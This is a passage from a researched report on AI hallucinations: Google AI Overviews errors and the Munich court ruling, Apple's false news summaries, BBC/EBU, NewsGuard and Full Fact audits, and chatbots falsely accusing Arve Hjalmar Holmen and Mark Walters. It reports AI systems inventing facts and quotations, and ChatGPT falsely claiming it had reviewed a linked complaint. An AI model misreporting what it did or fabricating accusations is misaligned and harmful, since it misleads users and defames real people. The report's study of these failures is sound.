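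The only precise figure in the post is that overviews broke Google's content policies on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries. This figure covers harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited content, so it is not an error rate. Google also wrote that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the extracts it already showed in search results, but published no accuracy rate for either.

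### The second glue answer

In June 2024 Colin McMillen, a software developer, searched for "how much glue to add to pizza" and got an overview that again recommended glue, this time citing news coverage of the original mistake. The Verge repeated the search and got the same result, with Business Insider's article as the source. A featured snippet also used the information.

The episode supports part of Google's explanation, since few people had ever asked how much glue a pizza needs and the most relevant pages were now reports about Google's error. But those reports presented the advice as a mistake, so the overview misrepresented them. The rocks overview, by contrast, had followed a page that did recommend eating rocks, though as a joke.

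Google's new restrictions did not prevent this. Its limits on satire and forum posts would not have excluded a news article, and its detector for nonsensical queries evidently missed this query. When 9to5Google and Fortune tried similar searches soon afterwards, no overview appeared. Google had written that it does not simply fix queries one by one, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it had made a broader repair or just switched off summaries about glue.

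Google may also have cut back overviews generally. Roytburg cites the marketing company BrightEdge, which found that the share of searches with an overview fell from 84% to 15%. Google disputed the numbers, saying BrightEdge had used an unrepresentative set of queries and included people who had opted out.

Journalists had fed the glue advice back to Google by accident. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, later planted a false claim on purpose, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprinted New York Times report from 2026. Germain published a blog post that ranked him first in a fictional hot dog eating championship in South Dakota. A day later, Google named him first among technology journalists known for competitive eating and cited the championship. Google replied that most such examples involve unrealistic searches. That is a fair response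 to this example, but a seller could use the same kind of page to be named a leading expert on a subject that customers do search for.

### Oumi's accuracy test

For the same report, The New York Times asked Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, to measure how often AI Overviews are right. Oumi used SimpleQA, the OpenAI test on which Kalai and colleagues tried their safeguard. Oumi ran the searches in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google moved to Gemini 3.

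Oumi describes an automated process in which a program entered each question into Google, took a screenshot of any overview, and collected the passages it cited. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether the overview gave the correct answer. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, then judged whether the cited passages supported each claim. An answer counted as ungrounded if any claim lacked full support.

The last two rows of the table follow from the published percentages.

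| Measure | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews with the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
| Correct overviews that were ungrounded | 37% | 56% |
| Correct and fully supported, as a share of all overviews | about 54% | about 40% |
| Overviews without the correct answer | 15% | 9% |

The newer system made fewer errors, but readers could confirm a smaller share of its answers from the cited passages. In the second test, Oumi found that 39% of overviews were correct and fully supported, and that the passages supported 67% of individual claims.

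Search probably accounts for much of the accuracy of AI Overviews. In Google's own testing, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time without search, and the company said that overviews are more accurate because they search first. Comparing that figure with the 9% error rate Oumi found for overviews gives only a rough idea of the effect of search, since the two tests may have differed in other ways.

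Some errors occurred even when the search found a page with the correct answer. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's website, which lists him, but stated that there was no record of his induction. Another overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home opened as a museum, but it opened in May 1986. Of the overview's three sources, one did not mention the date, another was imprecise, and the third, a Wikipedia page, gave both years.

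Google said that the study had "serious holes". SimpleQA's answer key contains some errors, and its questions do not resemble what people search for. Oumi replied that on Google's preferred alternative, a checked set containing about a quarter of the same questions, Gemini models score within about 3% of their SimpleQA results. This answers the objection about the key reasonably well, but not the one about unrepresentative questions, because the checked set comes from the same test. Real searches could be easier than SimpleQA, which Oumi calls challenging, and many ask for advice that has no single correct answer.

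The grounding figures have a weakness that is not among Google's reported objections. Oumi checked only the passages that overviews highlighted, not the full linked pages, and it could not see what text Google had given the model. Oumi might therefore have counted a claim as unsupported even though the evidence was further down the page. Oumi also analysed only overviews whose citations all pointed to passages it could locate, so the percentages do not cover all 4,326 searches.

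Oumi used AI models as judges, which adds some uncertainty, and checked them by hand on a very small sample. HallOumi did well on the 25 accurate overviews checked, wrongly flagging nothing as a hallucination and missing about 3%, presumably counting individual claims. The rise from 37% to 56% is more informative than either number alone because Oumi compared the versions on questions for which both runs had produced usable overviews and citations. Still, if Gemini 3 wrote longer answers, it had more chances to include an unsupported claim.

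### Wrong answers per million queries

An error rate of 9% means 90,000 wrong answers per million queries that produce an overview, compared with 150,000 under Gemini 2. These figures assume that ordinary queries are as difficult as SimpleQA's and that every overview without the correct answer misled somebody. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) assumes that only half of all searches produce an overview, in which case the 9% rate would mean 45,000 wrong answers per million searches.

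Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. On the same assumptions, that means about 225 billion wrong answers a year, or 26 million an hour. The New York Times also reported "tens of millions" an hour. These totals depend much more on the assumptions than on Oumi's measurement. If overviews failed a tenth as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA, they would give 9,000 wrong answers per million overviews, or still more than 60 million a day.

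The enormous totals reflect Google's size and are weak evidence of whether the product is improving. The fall from 15% to 9% is more relevant, and it is a real improvement on this test. But a single search is also more likely than before to return a correct answer whose cited passages do not fully support it.

### Health summaries

SimpleQA tests short facts such as names and dates, so it reveals little about medical advice. In January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation into AI Overviews on health. In one overview, Google advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said that following it could be dangerous, according to Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*. Experts told the Guardian that the opposite advice was correct.

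Another search was for the normal range of liver blood tests. The overview gave many numbers with little context and did not account for the patient's sex, age, ethnicity or nationality. Even if every number came from a real laboratory, the answer could still mislead, because readers might compare their results with a range that does not apply to them. A test that marks each answer right or wrong against a key, as Oumi's did, would not easily catch this kind of error.

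Google then turned off overviews for certain medical queries, according to Stuff (2026). The extra health safeguards it had announced in May 2024 had not been enough. The Guardian's examples don't provide an error rate, since reporters looking for bad answers will find more of them than a random sample would, but they show that a few medical mistakes could cause more harm than many wrong dates.

### The false claims about two publishers

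On 20 January 2026 somebody searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher, Verlagshaus24, together with the German word for "scam". Google's autocomplete suggests adding that word when a user enters the publisher's name. Google's AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the company as known for dubious business practices. A second search six days later produced a similar answer.

The overviews accused the publisher of luring customers into subscription traps, sending bills after phone calls that never took place, demanding payment twice and frequently changing its name. They linked the publisher to other companies with bad reputations. They also named GeraMond, a subsidiary's imprint for books and magazines on technology and history, though one overview misspelled it. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning, which was about a different business and did not mention either publisher.

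The publishers' lawyer complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process the complaint at that email address and referred the lawyer to an online form. The lawyer submitted the form, but a search on 10 February still returned much the same accusations. Two weeks later Google asked for more information. The publishers applied for a preliminary injunction, a provisional court order against repeating the claims.

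Google argued that the overviews were based on information from other websites. It produced customer reviews complaining about undelivered subscriptions and poor service, and forum posts mentioning a change of name and web address. The court found that customers' complaints did not prove the much more serious accusations, according to PPC Land's account of the full judgment. The German publishers' and booksellers' association declared in a sworn statement that the publishers had no connection with the disreputable companies.

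Part of this was a source error, because the model apparently attached allegations about one business to another. But it fabricated the connection between the businesses, which appeared on none of the linked pages. This is a worse failure than the glue answer, because a reader who followed the glue link would have found somebody recommending glue, while the law firm's article didn't mention the publishers. The case is also evidence against Google's 2024 claim that overviews generally don't make things up, though one case can't show how often they do.

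### Why the court treated the overviews as Google's own statements

On 28 May 2026 the court granted most of the injunction in case 26 O 869/26. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it violates the order.

German law distinguishes between a direct infringer, whose own conduct causes a violation, and an indirect one, who contributes to somebody else's. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that courts have long put ordinary search engines in the second group. A search engine that links to a defamatory page is liable only if it fails to act after being notified of an obvious violation. Google asked for the same treatment, relying on a 2018 decision by Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, which reasoned that search engines could not check every page in advance and that people could not use the internet without them.

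The Munich judges thought overviews were different because Google's system had composed new text. The text included a "Yes" in answer to the question, accusations arranged under new headings, and advice for readers. "Above all", the judges wrote, it contained claims that were not in the search results. They concluded that the claims were Google's own statements, and Google a direct infringer, because Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms.

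The reasons for protecting search engines also seemed weaker here. Google cannot easily check whether a stranger's website is accurate, but it can compare its own summary with the pages it draws on. People can also search the web without summaries. The judges added that Google's position would leave victims with little protection. The publishers could not sue the law firm for an accusation it had never made, and if Google had to remove only obvious violations, a falsehood that took investigation to disprove could stay online.

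Google's other defence was that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court compared an overview to a newspaper's front page. Under German press law, a publisher can be liable for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The judges added that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The tribunal in Moffatt had rejected a similar argument from Air Canada.

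Accounts of the warnings differ. The New York Times reported that every overview has fine print below it advising users to double-check the answer, while the Munich court found that the disputed text gave no sign of being unreliable. The German page did have a menu with further explanations, but users had to open it. A general warning would not have identified which accusation was false, and the law firm's article would not have corrected the error because it never mentioned the publishers.

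The court gave little weight to freedom of expression. It classed the statement about "dubious business practices" as an opinion, which German law protects even when unfounded, but this opinion rested on a false connection with other companies. It also did not express anyone's conviction, because an algorithm had produced it.

Google won on two points. The publishers failed to disprove an alleged link to a debt collection agency, and they had objected to a statement about unethical sales that neither overview contained. The court ordered Google to pay 80% of the court costs. Google argued that the matter was over because the texts had disappeared, but the court rejected this because the same system could generate them again.

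The judgment leaves open whether Google must check a statement before anyone complains about it. The judges suggested that it might not have to, but they did not need to decide this because the publishers had complained twice. If later courts adopt that limit, Google could publish a false accusation without having to check it until the victim notices and complains. Otherwise, Google would have to prevent such accusations beforehand, which is much harder for a system that writes new text for each search.

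### The appeal and later rulings

Google told Reuters that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not the way overviews work in general, and that it planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). It told The Decoder that overviews "are designed to reflect the information that exists on the web" (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). That description fits the glue answer better than the overview in the Munich case.

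No appeal ruling appears to have come out by early December 2026. The injunction is provisional, and it prohibits particular claims about two companies without requiring Google to meet any general standard of accuracy. Other German courts have reached compatible conclusions. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could in principle be liable for a false overview, but dismissed the case because the summary was not false. The Federal Court of Justice may consider related questions in a case from Hamm, where the court based liability on unfair competition law.

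On 24 September 2026 a court in Aachen applied the Munich reasoning to AI Mode, a part of Google Search that gives longer generated answers. According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), AI Mode had confused a doctor with another former professor and attributed that man's criminal conviction to him. Google had refused to act on the doctor's complaint. The judges thought it could have found the mistake by putting his objections to its own AI. Google's system can search the web, unlike the chatbot that Schwartz asked about its own citations, and it could have compared the doctor's account with its sources.

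## False news summaries and tests of assistants on current events

The Munich court held Google responsible for a summary that Google's system had written. About a year and a half earlier, Apple's iPhone software had shown readers a false news summary under the BBC's name, although the BBC had not reported the claim. Broadcasters and fact-checkers have since tested how often assistants get the news wrong.

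### Apple's false report about Luigi Mangione

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, includes a tool that summarizes notifications. When notifications from one app pile up, the phone puts a summary at the top of the stack, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione*.

On 13 December 2024, two days after the British launch, the tool condensed several BBC headlines into one line with three items. The first, "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", was false. Police had arrested Mangione that week over the killing of Brian Thompson, a health insurance executive, and he was in custody in Pennsylvania. Mediaite's *Apple Takes Heat Over False AI-Generated ‘News’ Alert* reported that the other two items, about Syria and South Korea, were correct.

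The BBC contacted Apple "to raise this concern and fix the problem", and Apple declined to comment, according to Class FM's *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, a copy of the BBC's report. Within days a journalism group urged Apple to remove the feature, TechSpot reported. In January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news apps. This stopped the errors but did not show that the model had improved, as was also the case when Google switched off some of its overviews.

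Other summaries were also wrong. Willison's *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* gives an example that Ken Schwencke noticed, in which a New York Times headline about the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu became "Netanyahu arrested". Pixel Envy's *BBC Complains to Apple Over Misleading Shooting Headline* describes a summary that called an anti-vaccine lawyer a "vaccine lawyer".

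### How shortening a true headline can make it false

A summary of a true text is reliably true only if everything in it follows from the original. A warrant authorises an arrest, so a headline about a warrant does not imply that an arrest has happened. Without the word "warrant", the headline still read fluently but meant something different. In the second example, dropping the prefix "anti-" reversed the lawyer's position.

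Headlines are hard to shorten safely because editors have already removed the spare words and usually give each fact only once. An article about Netanyahu would probably make clear in several places that he was still free, so a model that overlooked one sentence could still get the story right from another. A model that combines headlines may also attach a verb from one story to a person in another. Something similar may have happened with Mangione, the suspect in a shooting, but this is a guess. heise online's *False information from Apple Intelligence* noted that the original BBC headline was not known.

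The summaries count as hallucinations under the *HalluLens* definition because they contradicted the headlines that the model was given. Missing knowledge therefore does not explain these errors, and Kalai and colleagues' argument about rare facts does not apply.

Willison understood that the summaries came from an Apple model with 3 billion parameters that ran on the phone. He concluded that nobody should leave headline summaries to a language model without human review. Because the model is small, the case is weak evidence about the much larger models behind the main assistants.

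Larger models can also make this kind of mistake. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, describes an answer in which ChatGPT stated that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. The source gave both numbers but explained that researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the events. ChatGPT left this out, which made the share look like 11%, when the researchers had found that climate change intensified 86% of the events they investigated (25 of 29).

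### The BBC and EBU tests of 2025

In December 2024, the BBC ran its first test, putting news questions to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity. It graded 362 answers and found a significant problem in 51% of them. It published the results in February 2025.

The BBC then repeated the test with the EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters, to find out whether other countries and languages had the same problems. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 shared questions to the free versions of the same four assistants between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from audiences' actual searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible.

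In all, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to the shared questions without being told which assistant had written them. They looked for inaccuracies, unsupported claims, opinions presented as facts, added opinions that readers might attribute to the broadcaster, and missing context. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. An answer could count toward the 45% for lacking a proper source even if all its facts were correct. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had significant inaccuracies in their facts or quotations.

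The last two columns of the table are calculated from the counts in the EBU's report. The column for facts leaves out errors in direct quotations.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Facts | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini did worst overall, though it had the fewest significant factual errors. Its main fault was attribution. In 54% of its answers, it made a sourcing claim that was wrong or unverifiable, such as crediting a broadcaster without linking to it, compared with 4% or less for the other assistants. The EBU suggests that the opening request may have caused this, since Gemini seemed to comply by naming the broadcaster instead of finding its articles. If so, people who ask Gemini an ordinary question would see fewer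 false attributions than the test did. Its answers also had no direct link to a source 42% of the time, which would make them harder to check.

Some errors were fabrications. When the BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham were on strike, it quoted a trade union and the city council, but the quotations appeared in none of the sources it cited. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had a significant error in them. Several assistants also made up web addresses, some of them on the broadcasters' own sites.

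Out-of-date information was more common. In late May 2025 ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. It also told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, relying on a BBC article from 2006. These source errors differ from those in the glue and rocks cases, because the old article was presumably accurate when it was published.

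When two broadcasters asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it answered that this had not happened and that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station, instead of the planned eight days, after their spacecraft malfunctioned.

The assistants did much worse on some questions than on others. Not counting sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

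### How the answers changed between the two rounds

A fair comparison of the two rounds uses only the BBC's own answers, of which there were 237 in the second round. The 51% from the first round and the 45% from the second are not comparable, because most of the later answers came from other broadcasters and languages.

| Significant problems in BBC answers | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
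| Of any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

The overall fall is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in inaccuracies is less certain. On a rough calculation that treats the answers as independent, a six-point difference between samples of this size could easily be due to chance. The fall in inaccuracies also came mostly from Gemini, which improved from 46% to 25%. Copilot improved too, but ChatGPT and Perplexity did not.

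Two changes in method could have skewed the comparison in opposite directions. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, which may have hidden some of the progress. The organisers also had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so it probably contained fewer fast-moving stories, which are hardest for assistants. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times, which may be why its accuracy did not improve.

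The EBU and its members want to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, but no 2026 round appears to have been published by early December.

### What the broadcasters had at stake

The organisations that ran the study compete with AI assistants for readers. The report's foreword cites a 25% to 30% fall in the Financial Times' search traffic, and calls for publishers to have more control over how assistants use their work and for prominent links to it. It also urges regulators to consider whether assistants make public broadcasters' content easy enough to find. CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part in the study, is among the Canadian media companies suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

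These interests probably influenced what counted as a problem more than they influenced the facts. For example, several broadcasters objected to answers that relied on Wikipedia, though many readers would accept it as a source for the number of countries hosting a World Cup. Opinions wrongly attributed to a broadcaster also counted as a problem, though they may hurt its reputation more than they mislead the reader. But naming a dead pope as the current one is an error regardless of who is evaluating the answer. The 20% figure for inaccuracy is therefore less exposed to the broadcasters' interests than the 45% figure, which includes every complaint about sourcing.

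The organisers did not choose questions to trip up the assistants, and project teams reviewed every problem that a journalist had marked as significant. The share of answers with a significant problem still ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, though some graders may have been stricter than others, according to the report.

The Decoder criticized the first BBC test for having no independent reviewers and for not measuring how often human journalists make similar mistakes. Both criticisms also apply to the second test.

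### NewsGuard's audits and the end of refusals

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, keeps a catalogue of provably false claims spreading online and asks the leading chatbots about ten of them in each audit. In September 2025 it announced that the chatbots were giving false information at nearly twice the rate of a year earlier.

Every prompt is built around a known falsehood. Euronews (2025) reports that each claim is put to the chatbot as a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. One neutral question in August 2025 was whether the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep", a claim from a Russian influence operation. The results therefore show how well chatbots resist misinformation, including deliberate attempts to extract it, rather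 than how often they are wrong about the news in general.

The first two rows of the table come from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), and the other rows are derived from those two.

| Result | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| False claims as a share of prompts answered | 26% | 35% |

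The chatbots gave more false answers in 2025, but also more correct ones, because they had stopped declining to answer. Whether that is an improvement depends on how heavily false answers are penalized. If a correct answer earns one point and a false one loses nothing, the chatbots' score rises from 51 to 65 per hundred prompts. If a false answer loses one point, the score falls from 33 to 30, and if it loses three, the score falls from −3 to −40.

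The fact that chatbots stopped declining prompts may not explain the whole rise in false answers, because the share of their answers that were false also grew, from 26% to 35%. However, the prompts they declined in 2024 may have been the hardest. If so, answering them all would raise this share even if the chatbots had become no worse at the others.

NewsGuard blames much of the change on web search, which by its account replaced many refusals with source errors. Earlier chatbots often replied that their information stopped at a certain date. Once they could search, they answered almost everything, sometimes from sites that propagandists had set up for the purpose. The BBC and EBU also saw refusals fall, from 3% in the first round to 0.5% in the second.

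Inflection's Pi repeated false claims in 57% of its answers and Perplexity in 47%, compared with 17% for Gemini and 10% for Anthropic's Claude, according to AdNews' *AI false information rate nearly doubles* (2025). The Decoder noted that Perplexity had debunked every claim a year earlier. Each chatbot's score is based on about 30 answers (ten claims with three prompts each), so Claude's 10% represents only three false ones.

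NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results. It advertises its data for fine-tuning AI models and giving them guardrails (NewsGuard, 2025), so it benefits if AI companies and their customers think chatbots are bad at recognising falsehoods.

### Results since August 2025

The "nearly doubles" claim compares two single months, and the monthly results vary a great deal. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time that month, declined to answer 5% of the time and debunked the claim 75% of the time. Comparing August 2024 with July 2025 would have shown almost no increase in false answers and a large increase in correct ones. In June, false answers and refusals together had made up 40% of responses, which NewsGuard's *June 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) attributes to a surge of breaking news, including the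 war between Israel and Iran.

Such swings are expected because each audit uses only ten claims. If every chatbot repeated one of them in all three versions, that claim alone would add ten percentage points. The claims also change with the news, so each audit is a new test. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) puts the false share at just over 28%, between the July and August figures.

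In July 2026 NewsGuard ran a different experiment with the American broadcaster NPR, which had also taken part in the EBU study. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed the story was true. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

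NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search, counting a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. It found that chatbots left the false stories unchallenged less often than search engines did, and that the AI summaries on search pages did so most often. The comparison matters because people who give up chatbots may well go back to search engines, which can also mislead them.

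NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in France illegally. Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, but the magazine had never published it. The story came from a video that impersonated Le Point. Meta AI did not say until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

Google objected that many of the answers counted as failures gave users helpful context and links, and that such queries are rare. Their rarity is a fair objection to treating the results as an error rate for everyday use, but a weaker answer to NPR's question of whether governments can plant falsehoods in AI answers. Sources aligned with those governments appeared more often in Claude's answers that failed to debunk a story than in those that succeeded.

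Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better answer.

The 2026 result does not show that chatbots have improved. The 75% matches NewsGuard's figure for July 2025, but the later test covered fewer products and left out the malicious prompts, which should have made it easier. NPR also counted partly correct answers as failures, which may have made it harder. The best evidence of progress on news questions is still the BBC's comparison, which covers only about six months and shows a clearer gain in the overall quality of answers than in their accuracy.

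### Full Fact's daily questions

Most of these tests record what an assistant answered on one occasion. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, instead put the same 22 questions to leading models every day for ten weeks and published the first results in October 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports that five models were tested. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish report, names them as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

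Fact-checkers graded the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on civic questions. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the models answered many of the questions reliably and that none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. This is a better result than NewsGuard's audits would suggest, but Full Fact did not choose its questions solely to test known falsehoods, and official information on its subjects is usually easy to find.

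The most common weaknesses were giving an old policy or figure as the current one and presenting rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Outdated information could cost people money if it concerned a benefit they were entitled to. England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland often have different rules.

In a few cases a model gave inconsistent answers to the same question, and one model stopped answering coherently. Users normally ask a question only once, so they can't tell whether the answer they got is better than the model's usual one. A test that asks each question once may also rank one of two similar products above the other by luck, especially if it has only 30 questions.

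Full Fact argues that AI companies need independent auditors and offers its benchmark to meet that need, so it has an interest in finding problems. But its findings on misinformation were broadly favourable, so it does not seem to have been trying to exaggerate the problem.

Full Fact has found worse errors during its ordinary fact-checking. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv. It also misidentified a video of a recent London rally, which the Metropolitan Police had shared, as footage of a 2020 protest against lockdowns. Fact-checkers came across these answers while investigating misleading posts, so the examples don't provide an error rate. Identifying a new video is also harder than the benchmark's task, because the necessary evidence may not yet be online, whereas the rules on voter identification are on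 a government website.

Full Fact plans to publish further assessments over the next year. These should measure change better than NewsGuard's audits if Full Fact keeps the same questions and updates its reference answers when the law or the official figures change.

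## False accusations against real people

ChatGPT and Google's AI tools have attributed serious crimes to people who, as far as anyone knows, had never been accused of them. One of these people has complained to Norway's data protection authority, and others have sued for defamation in the United States. Apple's false headline about Luigi Mangione, by contrast, concerned a man whom police had already arrested.

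### Arve Hjalmar Holmen and the invented murders

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children* adds that the fabricated answer accused him of trying to kill his third son and said the case had shocked the nation.

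ChatGPT mixed the invented murders with facts about Holmen's life. It correctly gave his home town and the number, sex and ages of his children, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Silicon UK mentions only the age gap between two of the sons. These details made the story more dangerous, because an acquaintance who recognised them might trust the rest. Holmen said he was most afraid that someone would read the answer and believe it.

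The source of the true details is unclear. The Decoder could not reproduce the answer and did not have the full chat history, so earlier messages may have supplied some of these details. ChatGPT could have got Holmen's three sons right by chance, but it is less likely to have got the town right by chance as well. No source for the murder story is known, so it was probably a fabrication.

The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, took up the case. On 20 March 2025 it filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, alleging that OpenAI had broken the accuracy rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's main privacy law (noyb, 2025). noyb wants Datatilsynet to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the false output and fine-tune the model. OpenAI told Euronews that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that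 the chatbot had since gained web search.

Datatilsynet does not appear to have published a decision by early December 2026. Another regulator may decide the case, because under the GDPR the regulator in the country of a company's main European office usually leads, and OpenAI's is in Ireland. noyb directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company, hoping Datatilsynet would find that it had jurisdiction, according to a TechCrunch article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

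### Why little-known people are at special risk

A model may have seen an ordinary person's name a few times in its training data, perhaps in a list of race results, without learning much about that person. A user who asks "Who is this?" is in effect requesting a short biography. Published biographies usually give a home, a family and a reason the person is notable, and the model has learned that pattern. It can complete the pattern for an unknown person only by inventing the missing parts. Kalai and colleagues' argument about rare facts leads to the same prediction.

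This does not explain why ChatGPT's story was about murder. Perhaps private citizens often appear in the news because of a crime or an accident, which would make a court case a likely subject for a text about an otherwise unknown man, but this is a guess. noyb could not explain the story either. These cases also don't show how often assistants falsely accuse little-known people of crimes. OpenAI's PersonQA test wouldn't settle that, because its questions are about people whose details are publicly available.

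Little-known people also have more trouble refuting a false claim. Anyone who looked up a celebrity's supposed murder conviction would find recent news that contradicted it. A search for Holmen would have found little about him, although a careful reader might have wondered why there were no news reports of a crime that had supposedly shocked Norway. Holmen discovered the accusation only because he asked about himself.

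### Mark Walters and the lawsuit that did not exist

AI assistants can falsely accuse even famous people. In May 2023, one accused Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs the conversation from its logs.

Frederick Riehl, a friend of Walters who edits a gun-rights website, wanted a summary of a lawsuit the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against the attorney general of Washington state. Riehl sat on the foundation's board. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then started another chat and pasted only a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read the document.

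Riehl entered the link again. This time ChatGPT generated an apology, a claim to have reviewed the document, and a description of a case about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer. When Riehl asked once more whether it could read the link, it answered yes and identified the treasurer as Walters, who had never held the post. In his *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Walters adds that ChatGPT generated the full text of a complaint in a nonexistent case, Gottlieb v. Walters. The complaint's case number belonged to an unrelated lawsuit, as did the number on the fake Varghese opinion.

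Alan Gottlieb does run the foundation, and Walters is one of its spokesmen, so both names had probably appeared near the foundation's in ChatGPT's training data. That would explain why ChatGPT put them in the same story. ChatGPT summarised the complaint correctly in the chat where it was given the text, but in the other chat it first declined and then, when asked once more, invented a lawsuit.

Riehl telephoned Gottlieb, who confirmed that the accusation was false, and Riehl never published it. When Riehl challenged ChatGPT, it answered that the complaint appeared to be genuine. The next day Riehl and Walters entered the same prompts word for word, but ChatGPT did not repeat the accusation.

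### Why the Georgia court ruled for OpenAI

Walters sued OpenAI in June 2023. On 19 May 2025 Judge Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, gives the three grounds for the ruling: the output was not defamatory, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters had no damages to recover.

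A statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it as fact. Cason gave weight to OpenAI's warnings, including the notice below the text box about inaccurate information. Riehl had received ChatGPT responses stating that it could not open the link and that its training data ended before the lawsuit began. He also had reason to doubt the accusation because he had seen ChatGPT produce fabricated information before, had the real complaint, and knew that Walters was not the treasurer. Cason concluded that a reasonable user in his position would not have believed the accusation without checking it, and that Riehl had not believed it.

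Riehl mostly, but not completely, disbelieved ChatGPT's answer. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges his testimony that he suspected at one point that ChatGPT had found a different lawsuit against Walters in non-public files and was describing that one. He also searched online for accusations of embezzlement. OpenAI replied that no reasonable user could have thought the answer described a different lawsuit, since Riehl had asked about one particular document.

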